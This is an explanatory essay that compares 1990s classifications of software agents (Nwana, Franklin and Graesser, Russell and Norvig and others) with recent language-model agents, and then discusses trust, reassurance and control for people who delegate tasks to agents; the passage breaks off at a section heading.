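# Types of software agents and what each requires of the person who delegates to it

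## What a software agent was, and how it differed from an ordinary program

A software agent is a program that senses its surroundings and acts on them over time, usually on behalf of a user. The term spread among computer scientists around 1990, as they began building programs to sort a person's mail, arrange meetings, search networks and negotiate with one another. It came back in the 2020s for programs in which a large language model chooses the actions. A person who delegates to an agent gives it a task and the authority to carry it out, but stays accountable for the result. What that person has to specify beforehand, watch during the work and check afterwards may well depend on the kind of agent. Researchers in the 1990s drew up several rival lists of kinds, but they never agreed on what an agent was. The best-known list appeared in *Software Agents* (Nwana, 1996), which put the chance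 of a consensus definition at nil.

### Tools and delegates

Most people who used a computer in the early 1990s typed commands or, increasingly, pointed at things. In *Designing Agents as if People Mattered*, Erickson, an interface designer at Apple, describes the graphical interface as a world of objects. A folder is visible and passive, has a location, and may contain other things. Nothing moves unless the user moves it. Users can experiment with an unfamiliar object, since dragging will probably move it, double-clicking will probably open it, and the "undo" command reverses a mistake. Researchers called this style direct manipulation. The program is a tool that the user operates one step at a time.

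Direct manipulation works better for printing a file than for finding one article among thousands of sites, which was becoming an ordinary problem. According to *Software Agents* (Jennings and Wooldridge, 1996), a short survey for engineers, the World Wide Web grew from almost nothing in 1991 to as much as a third of internet traffic four years later. Jennings and Wooldridge thought people needed a trained assistant who knew their interests, searched on their behalf, followed up leads and threw out junk mail without getting bored. Hardly anyone could afford to hire one, so a program would have to do the work. Pattie Maes's group at MIT had already built a prototype, NEWT, which learned from its user which newsgroup articles to select. Jennings and Wooldridge expected programs to do much more before long. A user would ask for cinema tickets on Saturday night and a meal nearby afterwards, and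 the program would query the cinemas, then the restaurants, and change the film if no suitable table was available. They admitted that this was still beyond the state of the art.

Someone who delegates an evening's bookings to an agent no longer starts each action, and loses much of the control that a tool gives its user. Erickson describes an Apple building whose energy management system switched off the lights after hours. One Saturday evening, the lights went out while a father and his six-year-old daughter were inside. The girl asked who had turned them off and checked whether her father had done it. She then told him to make the computer do it again, but he could only wait for it to happen.

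Adults do little better with programs that act on their own. Undo works because the user has just performed the action and knows what to reverse. When the program has acted, the user may notice late or see only a side effect, and may not know where to look for the cause. An energy system might record that it shut off a certain power subsystem, while the person in the dark is looking for a way to control the fourth-floor lights. Erickson advised keeping both models in one interface but visibly separate, so that folders stay inert and users can tell which things on the screen may act by themselves.

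He also distinguished what a program can do without direct control from whether it appears on the screen as a character, two things that people confused when they used the word "agent". A program that schedules meetings by learned rules might appear as an electronic secretary with a face, or the same rules could run behind a public calendar that offers visitors the free slots. In both cases the owner has let a program decide who gets an appointment, so he has delegated that decision whether or not the program has a face. The face does affect what the owner expects of the program, often for the worse.

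### Forecasts and complaints

Companies took up the idea quickly. Nwana lists Apple, AT&T, IBM, Microsoft, Oracle and his own employer among those working on agents in 1996, and warns that an information-based organisation that stayed out might be committing "commercial hara-kiri". Most of the market forecasts came from the British research firm Ovum, and they are hard to reconcile. In *Intelligent Agents*, Wooldridge and Jennings (1995) give Ovum's figure as $3.5 billion worldwide by 2000. A year later they cite an Ovum report for £1.2 billion in the United States and Europe, which was then less than $2 billion. Nwana also uses Ovum's numbers, but gives at least $3.9 billion for the same two markets, up from $476 million in 1995, and calls such predictions perhaps overly optimistic. The forecasts probably differ partly because nobody had settled what to count.

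In another market survey, P. C. Janca predicted in 1995 that every significant application would have some agent functionality by 2000. A forecast like that can come true if existing programs are relabelled as agents, and relabelling was well under way. Nwana found an author who counted print monitors and automatic fax redial as agents, and he quotes two other writers, Wayner and Joch, who were waiting for a company to advertise its computer switches as "empowerment agents". Lenny Foner of MIT had complained in 1993 that most commercial "agents" were barely autonomous, unless running a batch job on a schedule counted as autonomy. *Software Agents*, a 1997 tutorial by the Intel engineer Millier, compares much of the talk about agents to the artificial intelligence hype of the 1980s. Even Jennings and Wooldridge, who were enthusiasts, thought the hype had reached a dangerous level. In 1995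 they had worried that "agent" would become a "noise" term, and they repeated the computer scientist Carl Hewitt's remark that the question "what is an agent?" embarrasses people in the field just as "what is intelligence?" embarrasses researchers in artificial intelligence.

### A component, or someone to hand work to

Not all of this was marketing. Two groups of researchers had good reasons to want the word, and they wanted it for different things.

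People who built distributed systems used "agent" to mean a component. Nwana traces this use to Hewitt's actor model of 1977, in which a program consists of self-contained objects that run at the same time and interact only by sending messages. Each object has its own internal state and a mail address. In *Software Agents*, Genesereth and Ketchpel (1994) took up the idea to help programs written by different people, at different times and in different languages, work together. They proposed a common agent communication language in which a message means the same to every agent, whereas in ordinary object-oriented programming its meaning can vary with the object that receives it. They counted a program as an agent if and only if it used such a language correctly, and they allowed that an agent could be as simple as a subroutine.

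Genesereth's later chapter, *An Agent-Based Framework for Interoperability*, illustrates the problem with two circuit-board design programs that need to share the positions of chips. One, on a Macintosh, records each position as a single integer, 65536 × column + row. The other, on a Unix workstation, records the row and column separately. Programmers could rewrite one of them, but in Genesereth's scheme the Macintosh program publishes the equation that relates its notation to rows and columns, and a system program called the facilitator translates between the two. Each software agent registers with its local facilitator, describes what it can do, and from then on must satisfy the requests that the facilitator passes to it. Genesereth writes that the agent "surrenders its autonomy", which is odd because nearly all the other definitions of the period put autonomy first.

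This account does not mention a user, so a chip-layout program that uses the language correctly is an agent whether or not anyone has asked it for anything.

The other group started with the person who delegates. Janca defined an agent as "a software entity to which tasks can be delegated", and a white paper from IBM described programs that carry out operations on behalf of a user or another program, with some independence and some knowledge of what the user wants. Neither definition specifies how the agent is built. One system can fit both groups' definitions. Nwana describes software at Carnegie Mellon University that planned a visitor's day by sending messages to the calendar agents of professors who might want to meet her. The programmer could treat a calendar agent as a component that answered messages in an agreed form, but the professor was giving it some control over his schedule,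 so only he had reason to care whether it knew that he disliked early meetings.

### What the main definitions add

Russell and Norvig's textbook (1995) gave the most permissive definition of the time. In its chapter *Intelligent Agents*, anything counts as an agent if one can regard it as sensing its surroundings and using effectors to act on them. They apply this to a calculator's square-root function, which perceives keystrokes and acts by displaying a number, and even to a clock, a degenerate case that perceives nothing. Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, object that if the environment is whatever supplies input and takes output, then every program is an agent. That is true, but it is a weak objection to Russell and Norvig, who offered the notion as a tool for analysing systems and expressly not as a way of dividing the world into agents and everything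 else.

Other researchers added conditions to separate agents from ordinary programs. Maes required the system to act autonomously in a complex, changing environment to achieve the goals or tasks it was designed for. Smith, Cypher and Spohrer, at Apple, added persistence, which distinguishes an agent from a subroutine that runs and returns. Later writers borrowed most freely from the "weak notion" of Wooldridge and Jennings, which has four properties. An agent is autonomous if it operates without direct intervention and has some control over its own actions and internal state. It has social ability if it interacts with other agents, and possibly people, through some communication language. It is reactive if it perceives its environment and responds in good time to changes there, and proactive if it also takes the initiative in pursuing goals. A program that waited for mail and filed it would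 be reactive. If it also noticed that a conference paper had been accepted and began looking up flights, as in one of Wooldridge and Jennings's imagined scenes, it would be proactive too.

Definitions of "autonomy" differ in a way that matters to anyone who delegates. Wooldridge and Jennings mean freedom from intervention. Russell and Norvig know that meaning but choose a stronger one, in which a system is autonomous to the extent that its own experience determines its behaviour. They give the dung beetle as an example of a creature that lacks this autonomy. It fetches a ball of dung to plug its nest, and if someone takes the ball away on the journey, it still goes through the motions of plugging the nest. A program that follows fixed rules all night with nobody watching is autonomous in Wooldridge and Jennings's sense but hardly at all in Russell and Norvig's. Its user can read the rules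 in advance, but can also expect the program to keep following them when circumstances change and they no longer serve their purpose.

Wooldridge and Jennings also describe a stronger notion, common in artificial intelligence, in which designers conceive or build the agent in terms of beliefs, intentions and obligations. But one can describe almost anything this way. In an example they borrow from Yoav Shoham, a light switch is a very cooperative agent that transmits current whenever it believes we want it to. The description is consistent but useless, because everybody already understands switches. Describing a system in terms of beliefs is useful only when the system is too complicated to explain mechanically. So whether a program counts as an agent in this strong sense depends partly on how much the observer knows about its workings. That makes the strong notion a poor criterion for a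 buyer, though it may be quite a good guide to when a user will start treating a program as if it had a mind.

IBM's definition adds a user, who gives the agent authority to act. Foner's requirements were the strictest. As Franklin and Graesser summarise him, an agent must collaborate and hold a dialogue with its user, be trustworthy, and degrade gracefully when the two misunderstand each other. A program could be autonomous, proactive and communicative and still not meet these conditions. They are mostly about whether a sensible person would trust the program with anything important, and Foner thought the products on sale in 1993 should be given only trivial tasks.

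### Franklin and Graesser's definition, clause by clause

Franklin and Graesser surveyed most of these proposals and then offered their own. They defined an autonomous agent as a system that is within an environment and part of it, and that senses the environment and acts on it over time, in pursuit of its own agenda and in a way that affects what it senses later. They expected the definition to fail in borderline cases, as they thought any sharp definition of a real thing must, but each clause is useful.

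A system is an agent only in relation to an environment that it is part of. A robot whose only sensors are cameras stops being an agent in a dark room, because it can no longer sense its surroundings.

A software agent senses and acts on its own, so no one needs to feed it input or interpret its output. The calculator in Russell and Norvig's example needs a person to do both.

"Over time" means that the system keeps running, whereas an ordinary program runs once and then, as they put it, "goes into a coma" until somebody calls it again.

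The clause "in pursuit of its own agenda" covers agendas that designers built in, as they always have for software agents. Franklin and Graesser imagine an agent whose only drive is to do whatever George tells it. It consults George, then obeys him. They conclude that it is still acting autonomously, if only just, because both steps serve its own drive. A perfectly obedient program can therefore be an autonomous agent, so the clause excludes far fewer programs than its wording suggests.

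The most distinctive condition is that the agent acts *so as to affect what it senses later*, and their notation helps to make this exact. E(t) is the state of the environment at time t. Later states depend on the agent's actions, A, and everything else that happens, P. The agent's sensors return only a projection of E(t) onto the features they can detect. To meet the condition, what the agent does now must affect what its sensors pick up at some later time, so that agent and environment form a loop.

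A thermostat meets Franklin and Graesser's definition of an agent, and so does a bacterium. The thermostat senses the temperature, switches the heating, and later senses a temperature it has helped to produce. Franklin and Graesser accept both as extreme cases and do not see them as a problem.

Franklin and Graesser's standard example of an ordinary program is payroll software, which takes in hours and rates and puts out payments. They say it isn't an agent because its output would not normally affect its later input and because it lies idle between runs. Their claim that this holds however broadly one defines an environment seems too confident, since a payroll program could start itself on the 25th of each month and begin from the year-to-date totals it wrote the month before. It would then read its own earlier output and run without anyone calling it. Franklin and Graesser recognize half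 of this difficulty when they ask whether IBM's "some degree of independence" would cover a payroll program that called itself on a set day. The boundary between programs and agents therefore falls within ordinary office software, and a small change in how someone schedules a program can move it from one side to the other.

A spell checker that a writer runs on a finished document is typically not an agent, for the same reasons as the payroll program. One that monitors typing and corrects words on the fly "might well be" an agent, since it runs continuously and goes on reading the text it has altered. Both checkers do the same task, perhaps with the same dictionary, so Franklin and Graesser conclude that one cannot define software agents by their tasks.

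Computer viruses also qualify as software agents. Franklin and Graesser sketched a taxonomy that includes them as a class, beside programs for particular tasks and programs for entertainment. Jennings and Wooldridge remarked that mobile agents, which move from one computer to another to do their work, have most of the hallmarks of a virus.

### Acting, and acting for someone

Franklin and Graesser found two everyday uses of the word "agent" behind the definitions: one who acts, and one who acts in place of another with permission. They defined the first, because anyone who acts in place of another must also act. That was reasonable for telling agents from programs, but their definition includes bacteria and viruses, and it omits everything a user needs to know about a delegate, starting with who asked it to do what.

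The virus is the clearest case of an agent acting without delegation. Its writer may have given it something like a task, but had no authority over the machines it would run on and so had none to pass along. The owners of those machines have delegated nothing, yet the virus acts on their files. A householder who uses a thermostat has delegated, in a small way. She sets a temperature, the device controls the boiler, and if the house is cold she can notice and turn the dial. A spell checker that corrects as its user types has authority over her prose, and if it changes a client's surname, she has to apologise.

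Payroll software is not an agent by Franklin and Graesser's definition, yet an employer who runs it relies on it heavily and is responsible if the wages are wrong. This makes it hard to use the definition of an agent to decide where responsibility begins. The employer still has an easier task than someone who delegates to an agent, because the program performs a known calculation on known figures and a clerk can repeat any line of it. An agent chooses some of its own actions, in circumstances its user may not see, so the user has to supply more at the start and check more at the end.

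Jennings and Wooldridge give the example of a program that filters a user's email and deletes a very important message. The program still meets Franklin and Graesser's definition of an agent, because it senses its environment, acts on it over time, follows its agenda and affects what it will sense next. The deletion is a mistake only because the mail belongs to someone who wants to read it.

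## The competing classifications and how they sort the same programs

Under the definitions of the 1990s, a mail filter, a flight-booking program and a video-game character could all count as agents. Someone delegating a task needs to know which of these she has. Nwana, then at BT's research laboratories, thought arguments over the definition of "agent" were sterile. When he had to give one, he described a component of software or hardware that acts "exactingly" to accomplish its user's tasks, but he preferred to treat "agent" as an umbrella term and define the types it covers.

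### How Nwana built his list

Nwana started by dividing agents in several separate ways. One division was between mobile and static agents. Another was based on how an agent decides what to do. A deliberative agent uses an explicit, symbolic model of its world to plan and to negotiate with others, while a reactive agent has no such model and responds directly to the present situation.

He then chose three attributes that an agent should ideally have. Autonomy meant that the agent worked without human guidance, had its own goals and took some initiative. Cooperation meant working with other agents, which requires a language for communication. Learning meant improving through experience. He drew these attributes as overlapping circles and named the overlaps. Agents strong in autonomy and cooperation are collaborative agents. Those strong in autonomy and learning are interface agents, which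 learn from a user how to help in an application. Agents with cooperation and learning but no autonomy would be "collaborative learning agents", and an agent with all three attributes would be a smart agent. The names are based on an agent's main strengths, so a collaborative agent may also learn a little.

Two kinds of mobility, two kinds of reasoning and four overlaps already give sixteen combinations, including the "mobile reactive interface agent". Nwana found such names unwieldy but thought researchers might need them. In 1994 Lashkari and colleagues described e-mail assistants that also worked with one another, and Nwana classified these as static collaborative interface agents.

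He classified agents by role too, but only by major roles. He counted managing information from the web as a major role, so information agents are one of his types. He left out minor roles, such as writing reports or giving help, because including them all would have made the list too long. He also added hybrid agents, which combine two or more approaches in a single program.

Nwana treated some other attributes as secondary, including whether an agent tells the truth, whether it fails gracefully, and whether a person can trust it enough to risk delegating to it. A researcher sorting prototypes can reasonably leave trust for later, but a person with a task to delegate has to consider it first and can't expect the list to settle it.

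Because agents "exist in a truly multi-dimensional space", Nwana thought a table with two or three dimensions would be incomplete. He collapsed the dimensions into a single list of seven types: collaborative, interface, mobile, information, reactive, hybrid and smart agents. He left out collaborative learning agents because he knew of none. Static and deliberative agents have no separate entries, although many of the agents he surveyed were both. He included smart agents although the category had no members. They would act autonomously, cooperate and learn equally well, and Nwana expected nothing close to them for at least seven years.

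### Hybrid agents and heterogeneous systems

Nwana's main example of a hybrid is InteRRaP, an architecture from the German Research Centre for Artificial Intelligence. Its designers tested it on simulated forklift robots in a loading dock. The bottom layer consists of rules that link situations to actions, so that the robot can react quickly. The middle layer plans the robot's own actions, and the top layer makes joint plans with other robots and resolves conflicts. The same robot may therefore follow a fixed rule at one time and a negotiated plan at another. *Architectures and applications of intelligent agents* (Müller, 1998) explains that a layer becomes active only when the layer below it cannot deal with the situation, and that its decisions then pass back down as commands.

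Nwana thought a hybrid agent was worth building only if it did better than an agent using a single approach. He also repeated the common complaints that hybrid designs tend to be ad hoc and to suit only one application. The hybrids he described all combined reactive and deliberative methods, but his definition is much wider. He says mobile agents also cooperate, so one could call most of them hybrids.

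A heterogeneous agent system contains two or more separate agents of different types, possibly including hybrids. Nwana did not count it among his seven types because it is an arrangement of agents. His example is the Palo Alto Collaborative Testbed (PACT), which joined four existing engineering systems through thirty-one agent-based programs on fifteen workstations and microcomputers. The programs exchanged messages through facilitators, which act as go-betweens in Genesereth's scheme.

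Programmers can bring an old program into a system like this by rewriting it completely, inserting code that lets it use the common language (a wrapper), or leaving it unchanged and attaching a separate program that translates its messages (a transducer). The old program then counts as an agent by Genesereth and Ketchpel's definition. Nwana reports that definition without endorsing it, and it fits badly with his circles. He excluded most expert systems because they neither cooperate nor learn, and it is not clear that adding a transducer would change that.

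### What the reviewers objected to

Two reviewers of Nwana's paper objected to the typology before publication. One argued that information, interface and collaborative agents are defined by what they do, whereas "mobile", "reactive" and "hybrid" describe the underlying technology. This reviewer wanted a two-dimensional classification, so that a program could have one label for what it does and another for how it is built.

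Nwana replied that collaborative and interface agents are named for what they are, and only information agents for what they do. He argued that reactive agents were more than a technology because the researchers who built them had a distinct theory of intelligence, but he conceded that an agent need not be mobile. He had tried a more hierarchical version in an earlier draft and found it less clear. He said that other typologies were equally contentious and that he had "deliberately traded in accuracy for clarity".

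This does not really answer the objection. If some types depend on what an agent is and another depends on what it does, the list still mixes two criteria, and one program can meet both. Nwana more or less admits this when he discusses information agents. He had classed two MIT programs, Letizia and the news filter NEWT, as interface agents. But both find information for their users, and he says he would not argue with a researcher who preferred to call them information agents.

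Nwana's list is more convincing as a guide to research communities. Collaborative agents came from distributed artificial intelligence, interface agents came largely from Maes's group at MIT, and mobile agents owed much of their fame to the company General Magic. Nwana came close to saying this himself when he said the typology showed the main contexts in which the software literature used the word "agent".

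### The list against its own rule

Nwana also excluded any program that falls outside the overlaps of his circles, so an agent must have at least two of autonomy, cooperation and learning. He ruled out expert systems on this basis. He also ruled out spiders, the programs that explore and index the web, because they generally neither learn nor collaborate with other spiders.

The Internet Softbot, which Oren Etzioni and Daniel Weld built to plan and issue the internet commands that would satisfy a user's request, is harder to classify. Nwana called it an information agent because learning was not its crucial feature, but it does remember a few things. Once it has worked out which Mitchell at Carnegie Mellon a user means, it keeps a record of the Mitchells there and can skip the search next time. It therefore qualifies as an agent under the rule, with autonomy and a little learning. Without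 this memory it could still plan and carry out the same requests, with some repeated work, but it would no longer qualify. Counting its exchanges with the user as cooperation might let it qualify again, but expert systems would then probably qualify too.

Nwana's general description of information agents conflicts with the rule more directly. He writes that they may or may not cooperate and may or may not learn, so an information agent could do neither.

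Reactive agents fit Nwana's criteria less well than the Softbot does. Pengi, a program that plays a video game by responding to whatever is happening on the screen, has no other agents to cooperate with. Its designers analysed the game and hard-wired its strategies, so it does not learn them. It may not be autonomous in Nwana's sense either, because he counts initiative as a key element of autonomy and contrasts it with simply responding to the environment, which is roughly how he describes a reactive agent.

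Some groups of reactive agents might meet Nwana's rule for what counts as an agent, if it is read generously. Müller describes a simulation by Luc Steels in which robots collect samples on a distant planet and drop crumbs that lead other robots to the best sites. Müller calls this "reactive cooperation", but the robots have no language, and Nwana says that agents need one to cooperate. Either the rule is too strict or one of the seven types consists mostly of things that are not agents. The rule is easier to give up, because Nwana had already said that he did not claim his three attributes were a necessary or sufficient set.

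### The rival schemes

Franklin and Graesser tried classifying agents in a tree, as biologists classify organisms. Autonomous agents divide into biological, robotic and computational agents. Computational agents divide into software agents and artificial-life agents, which inhabit simulated worlds. Software agents divide into task-specific agents, entertainment agents and viruses. The criterion changes down the tree from what an agent is made of to what it is for. The lowest groups are also very coarse, since Letizia and the Softbot would both be task-specific agents.

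Franklin and Graesser had more success classifying agents by property. They listed nine properties, four of which every agent has by definition. The other five are optional. An agent may communicate with other agents, learn, move between machines, act flexibly instead of following a script, or have a "character" with a personality and emotional state. The possible combinations of these five give 2⁵ = 32 classes. A program that gains a property moves to a neighbouring class, and nobody has to decide whether it is "really" a learning agent or a mobile one.

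Franklin and Graesser require every agent to be goal-oriented, which they define as not simply acting in response to the environment, yet the thermostat, one of their own examples, does little else. Their use of "reactive" can also mislead. They apply it to every agent, including a planner such as the Softbot, because every agent responds in a timely way, while Nwana uses it for agents that have no symbolic model of the world.

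José Brustoloni's 1991 scheme, which Franklin and Graesser summarise, has three classes. A regulation agent reacts to each input as it arrives and always has a response ready, without planning or learning. A planning agent may plan by solving problems from scratch, adapting past cases or using operations research. An adaptive agent plans and also learns. The scheme has no class for programs that learn without planning, as several of MIT's interface agents seem to have done. Brustoloni also required an agent to act in the real world. Franklin and Graesser took this to exclude software, although they call his scheme a taxonomy of software agents.

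Jennings and Wooldridge divided agents roughly by how much the user has to ask for. "Gopher" agents follow fixed rules, for example by reporting when a share price moves 10% from its mean. "Service performing" agents carry out a well-defined request, such as finding the cheapest flight to Paris. "Predictive" agents, which Nwana calls proactive, offer help without being asked. One might tell a user who likes safaris that a travel firm has cut its prices for South Africa.

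Nwana thought this classification too general and simplistic. Unlike his own list, though, it indicates whether a program will act before the delegator asks. But its classes overlap. Jennings and Wooldridge class their imagined cinema-booking program as service-performing, then suggest that it might check the time of the last train home without being asked.

The textbook by Russell and Norvig (1995), *Artificial Intelligence*, sorts agents by how they choose an action:

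- A simple reflex agent matches its current input to a rule that links conditions to actions.
- A model-based reflex agent also has an internal state, with which it tracks parts of the world that it cannot see at the moment.
- A goal-based agent considers which actions would bring about a situation it wants.
- A utility-based agent compares outcomes by how desirable they are, so it can weigh one goal against another.

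The designs run from the least general to the most general, and a designer can add learning to any of them.

IBM's white paper rates agents on three axes instead of sorting them into classes. Agency is the agent's degree of autonomy and authority, intelligence is the degree to which it reasons and learns, and mobility is the degree to which it travels through the network. Every agent has a position on each axis, so a mobile agent can be intelligent without belonging to two types. This is the only scheme that includes authority in its measurements. The axes have rough stages but no units, so two people could easily disagree about where a program belongs.

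Müller came closest to what Nwana's reviewer had asked for by classifying an agent's construction separately from its use. An agent's construction can be reactive, deliberative, interacting or a hybrid of these. Its use falls into one of six types, depending on whether the agent is hardware or software and whether it mainly works alone, with other agents or with people. He pointed out that a softbot can have a reactive, deliberative or hybrid design.

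### Five programs under five schemes

The differences between the schemes are easier to see when they are applied to the same programs. Letizia looks for pages that may interest its user while she browses. The Telescript example is an agent, written in General Magic's language for mobile agents, that a traveller sends out to book a flight. Pleiades is the Carnegie Mellon system that arranges the visitor's schedule.

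Nwana placed all five programs himself, and Franklin and Graesser call the Softbot a planning agent. The other entries apply each scheme's definitions to the programs as Nwana describes them, and some are debatable. "Communicative" covers only communication with other agents, because counting communication with people would include almost any program. Flexibility is missing because "not scripted" is too vague to distinguish these five programs.

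| Program | Nwana's type | Optional properties in Franklin and Graesser | Brustoloni | Jennings and Wooldridge | Russell and Norvig |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letizia | Interface | Learning | No class: it adapts but does not plan | Predictive | Model-based reflex, or utility-based if its guesses about interest count as utilities |
| Softbot | Information | Learning, slightly | Planning, or adaptive if its small memory counts | Service-performing | Goal-based |
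| Telescript agent | Mobile | Mobile, communicative | Depends on its program | Service-performing | Depends on its program |
| Pleiades | Collaborative | Communicative, learning | Adaptive | Service-performing | Goal-based |
| Pengi | Reactive | None | Regulation | No class: it performs no service for a user | Simple reflex |

Most of the disagreements arise because the schemes sort programs by different criteria. Nwana separates the Softbot from Pleiades because the Softbot finds information and Pleiades consists of agents that work together. Both plan to satisfy a user's request, so they fall in the same class under Russell and Norvig's scheme and under Jennings and Wooldridge's. Schemes that use the same criterion largely agree. Nwana, Brustoloni, and Russell and Norvig all have a class for programs that respond without planning, and Pengi is in that class in all three schemes.

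Two of the Telescript agent's entries depend on its program because mobility describes only where an agent runs. A traveller could send out a short list of fixed preferences or a program that plans the whole journey, and either would be a mobile agent. The literature is sometimes unclear about whether an agent moves at all. Müller writes of softbots that "move through the Internet", but Etzioni and Weld's Softbot stays where it is and sends commands to other machines.

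A program's classification also depends on what counts as a single agent. Pleiades contains some agents that perform tasks and others that look up information for them. Nwana calls both kinds collaborative, but if they were labelled differently, the whole could be described as a heterogeneous system. Franklin and Graesser discuss a similar case, a file-maintenance program called Sumpy. Its parts move through the file system, compress files, back them up and put Sumpy to sleep when the computer is busy. Each part meets their definition of an agent, so they count Sumpy as both an agent and a multi-agent system. Müller divides ShopBot, a shopping program, into an assistant that maintains the user's profile and an autonomous agent that does the shopping. The shopper deals with the assistant and could easily assume that the whole program is of the same type.

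### What became of the list

Three years later, Nwana and Ndumu's *A Perspective on Software Agents Research* (1999) no longer used the seven types. It divided the field in two, as some of the main conferences did: multi-agent systems, and personal and information agents, which included mobile agents. It had no section on reactive or hybrid agents.

They found little discernible progress in the field since 1994, and thought that year's Softbot was arguably still the state of the art in information agents. Personal agents had mostly retreated from watching a user at work to using a profile of her on the web. Researchers had built hundreds of experimental mobile-agent systems but had no clear application that required them.

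Nwana and Ndumu organised much of this assessment around problems. Their example is a program that arranges a trip from a town near London to the American east coast. It has to find sources of information, communicate with them, and share their meanings for terms such as "first leg". It also has to work with old airline databases, plan the journey, and watch for events that might disrupt the plan. An information agent faces nearly all of these problems, and a mobile agent faces them too, along with security and the difficulties of running on a remote machine. A developer can therefore learn rather little from an agent's type about what will be hard to build.

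In 1999, Nwana and Ndumu also took back part of Nwana's 1996 case for collaborative agents. Nwana had given modularity, speed, reliability and the large size of some problems as reasons to use them. He and Ndumu wrote that none of these called for a multi-agent system. They argued that a new field is "only defined by its problems, not its methods/techniques".

*Nwana's typology and the rise of software agents*, part of the developer guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, credits Nwana with classifying agents by six attributes: autonomy, social ability, reactivity, proactivity, learning and mobility. His paper discusses all six but does not use them as a classification, and the first four make up Wooldridge and Jennings's weak notion of agency. The guidance omits his seven types. It also credits him with defining an agent as something that functions continuously and autonomously in an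 environment, a definition Jeffrey Bradshaw had attributed to Yoav Shoham.

Papers from 2025 and 2026 on agents built around language models divide agents in various other ways, many of them also from the 1990s or earlier. *Agentic Discovery* (2025) starts with deliberative and reactive agents, then adds service agents, embodied agents and "AI agents", which use a model to choose their actions. *AI Agents* (2025) divides agents into embodied, conversational, collaborative and autonomous ones. The classes in both lists overlap, which is the fault Nwana's reviewers complained of. For example, a robot that talks and works with other robots would belong in at least three of the four classes in *AI Agents*.

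The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) refers back to robotic assistants, swarms, and agents that reason from explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (2025) sorts agents into generations, with language-model agents as the third. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (2026) defines an agent by the four properties of the weak notion together with strong reasoning, and its definition includes no types.

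*Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* (2025) adopts Russell and Norvig's designs, with learning agents as a fifth type, but states that it will refer to agents without specifying their type. It instead classifies the relationship between agent and person. The two may pursue separate goals in the same environment, divide a shared task, or control one task jointly.

A single language-model agent now does the work of several types, which is one reason to leave types aside. *Semantic Web and Software Agents* (2025) describes one that breaks a task into parts, searches the web, calls other programs to carry out actions, and summarises the results for its user. If she asks it to compare flights and book the best one, it is an information agent in Nwana's terms while it compares them, but that label doesn't cover paying for the ticket, which she has also authorised it to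 do.

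## What a person must supply when delegating a task

A traveller who lets a software agent buy her plane ticket has to decide how much it may spend, whether it may buy one she can't change, and how she will find out what it bought. Managers make much the same decisions when they hand work to subordinates. *Delegating to Software Agents* (Milewski and Lewis, 1997) reviews research on delegation for advice on designing agents. It reports no experiment, so it is better evidence about problems in delegating to people than in delegating to programs.

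### Why people keep work to themselves

Managers often avoid delegating, and Milewski and Lewis attribute this to the extra work and worry that delegating involves. A manager who delegates has to judge whether someone else is competent, explain the task and monitor the work. She may also feel anxious about losing control of a result she is still responsible for.

Explaining a task to a program may take more work than explaining it to a person. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical research-group leader whose agent sorts her mail, drafts replies and arranges meetings. A human secretary would learn from colleagues that unpublished results are confidential, and she could ask him whether he understood why that mattered. An agent hasn't learned the job this way, and talking to it may not change how it behaves later. She therefore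 has to write down reasons that she could leave unsaid with a human secretary.

People can remain anxious about control even after an agent produces a good result. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) gave 20 computer science undergraduates five everyday tasks to complete with OpenClaw, an agent that can read and write files, run commands and send email. Students regretted delegating when the agent acted without first showing them what it would do, even if they rated the output as successful. Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret", and designers will miss it if they measure only whether the agent finished the task.

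### Trust that matches the agent

Milewski and Lewis describe trust as a set of expectations about competence, responsibility and persistence. A booking agent is competent if it can find and buy a suitable ticket. It is responsible if it puts the traveller's interests ahead of, for example, a commission from an airline, and persistent if it will keep behaving as it does now. Evidence for one of these qualities may not be evidence for another. A year of good bookings suggests that the agent is competent, but it is weak evidence of persistence if the company has just replaced the agent's language model.

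The aim is calibrated trust, or trust that matches how the agent performs. A traveller who trusts her agent too much may not discover a wrong booking until she is at the airport. If she trusts it too little, she will look up every fare again, and delegating will save her little or no work.

The students in the OpenClaw study seem to have adjusted their trust to the task. They trusted the agent least when it had to email a professor, rating their trust at 3.10 out of 5 and their wish for it to ask first at 4.65. Checking an assignment before submission carried higher stakes but did not get the same reaction. Pochampally and colleagues think this was because someone else sees an email and the sender can't take it back, whereas a student can verify the result of a check.

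What people do may differ from what they say they want. Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026), in *Delegating or Doing?*, had 73 undergraduates carry out sixteen small jobs in a content management system, such as creating a post or deleting a user. Fifty had an AI assistant that could do the jobs on request. They sent it slightly more messages per task for deletions (0.386) than for updates (0.250), although a deletion is harder to undo. About half the variation in how much they used the assistant came from differences between participants. The higher rate for deletions is weak evidence that people ignore risk, because a count of messages can't show how carefully someone worded a request, and a wrong deletion in a system built for the experiment presumably hurt nobody. Still, it suggests that designers shouldn't rely on users to hold back when an action is dangerous.

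### Reassurance and real control

In *How Might People Interact with Agents*, the cognitive scientist Donald Norman (1994) wrote that the main difficulties he foresaw with agents were "social, not technical". People need to feel in control of their lives, and he asked what would happen to that feeling once programs chose people's reading, ranked their mail and made their appointments.

Norman's remedy was to give users a conceptual model, an understandable picture of what their agents are doing and why. Users should be able to trace the sequence of an agent's actions and undo any they think unwarranted. They should also be confident that the agent will keep private matters private and ask before it does anything expensive. He expected new users to want a report of every action but to find the reports annoying once they trusted the agent, so users should be able to reduce the reporting. The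 full record should remain available because users may still want to check it, as many people like to review their bank statements even though they seldom find an error.

Nwana agreed that Norman's question was important but disagreed about the technical hurdles, because he had found very demanding problems in most of the types of agent he surveyed. He added that a user might fear, for example, coming home from work to find that her agent had negotiated for and bought a used car, or had run up a huge credit card bill.

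The two men agreed more than this exchange suggests. Norman had already written that guaranteeing control would not be easy, that large systems do run amok, and that people's lack of confidence in automation was justified. Reassurance also depends on the engineering, because a reassuring progress display on an agent that nobody can stop would make its user feel better but lead her to trust the agent more than she should.

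### Controls before, during and after the work

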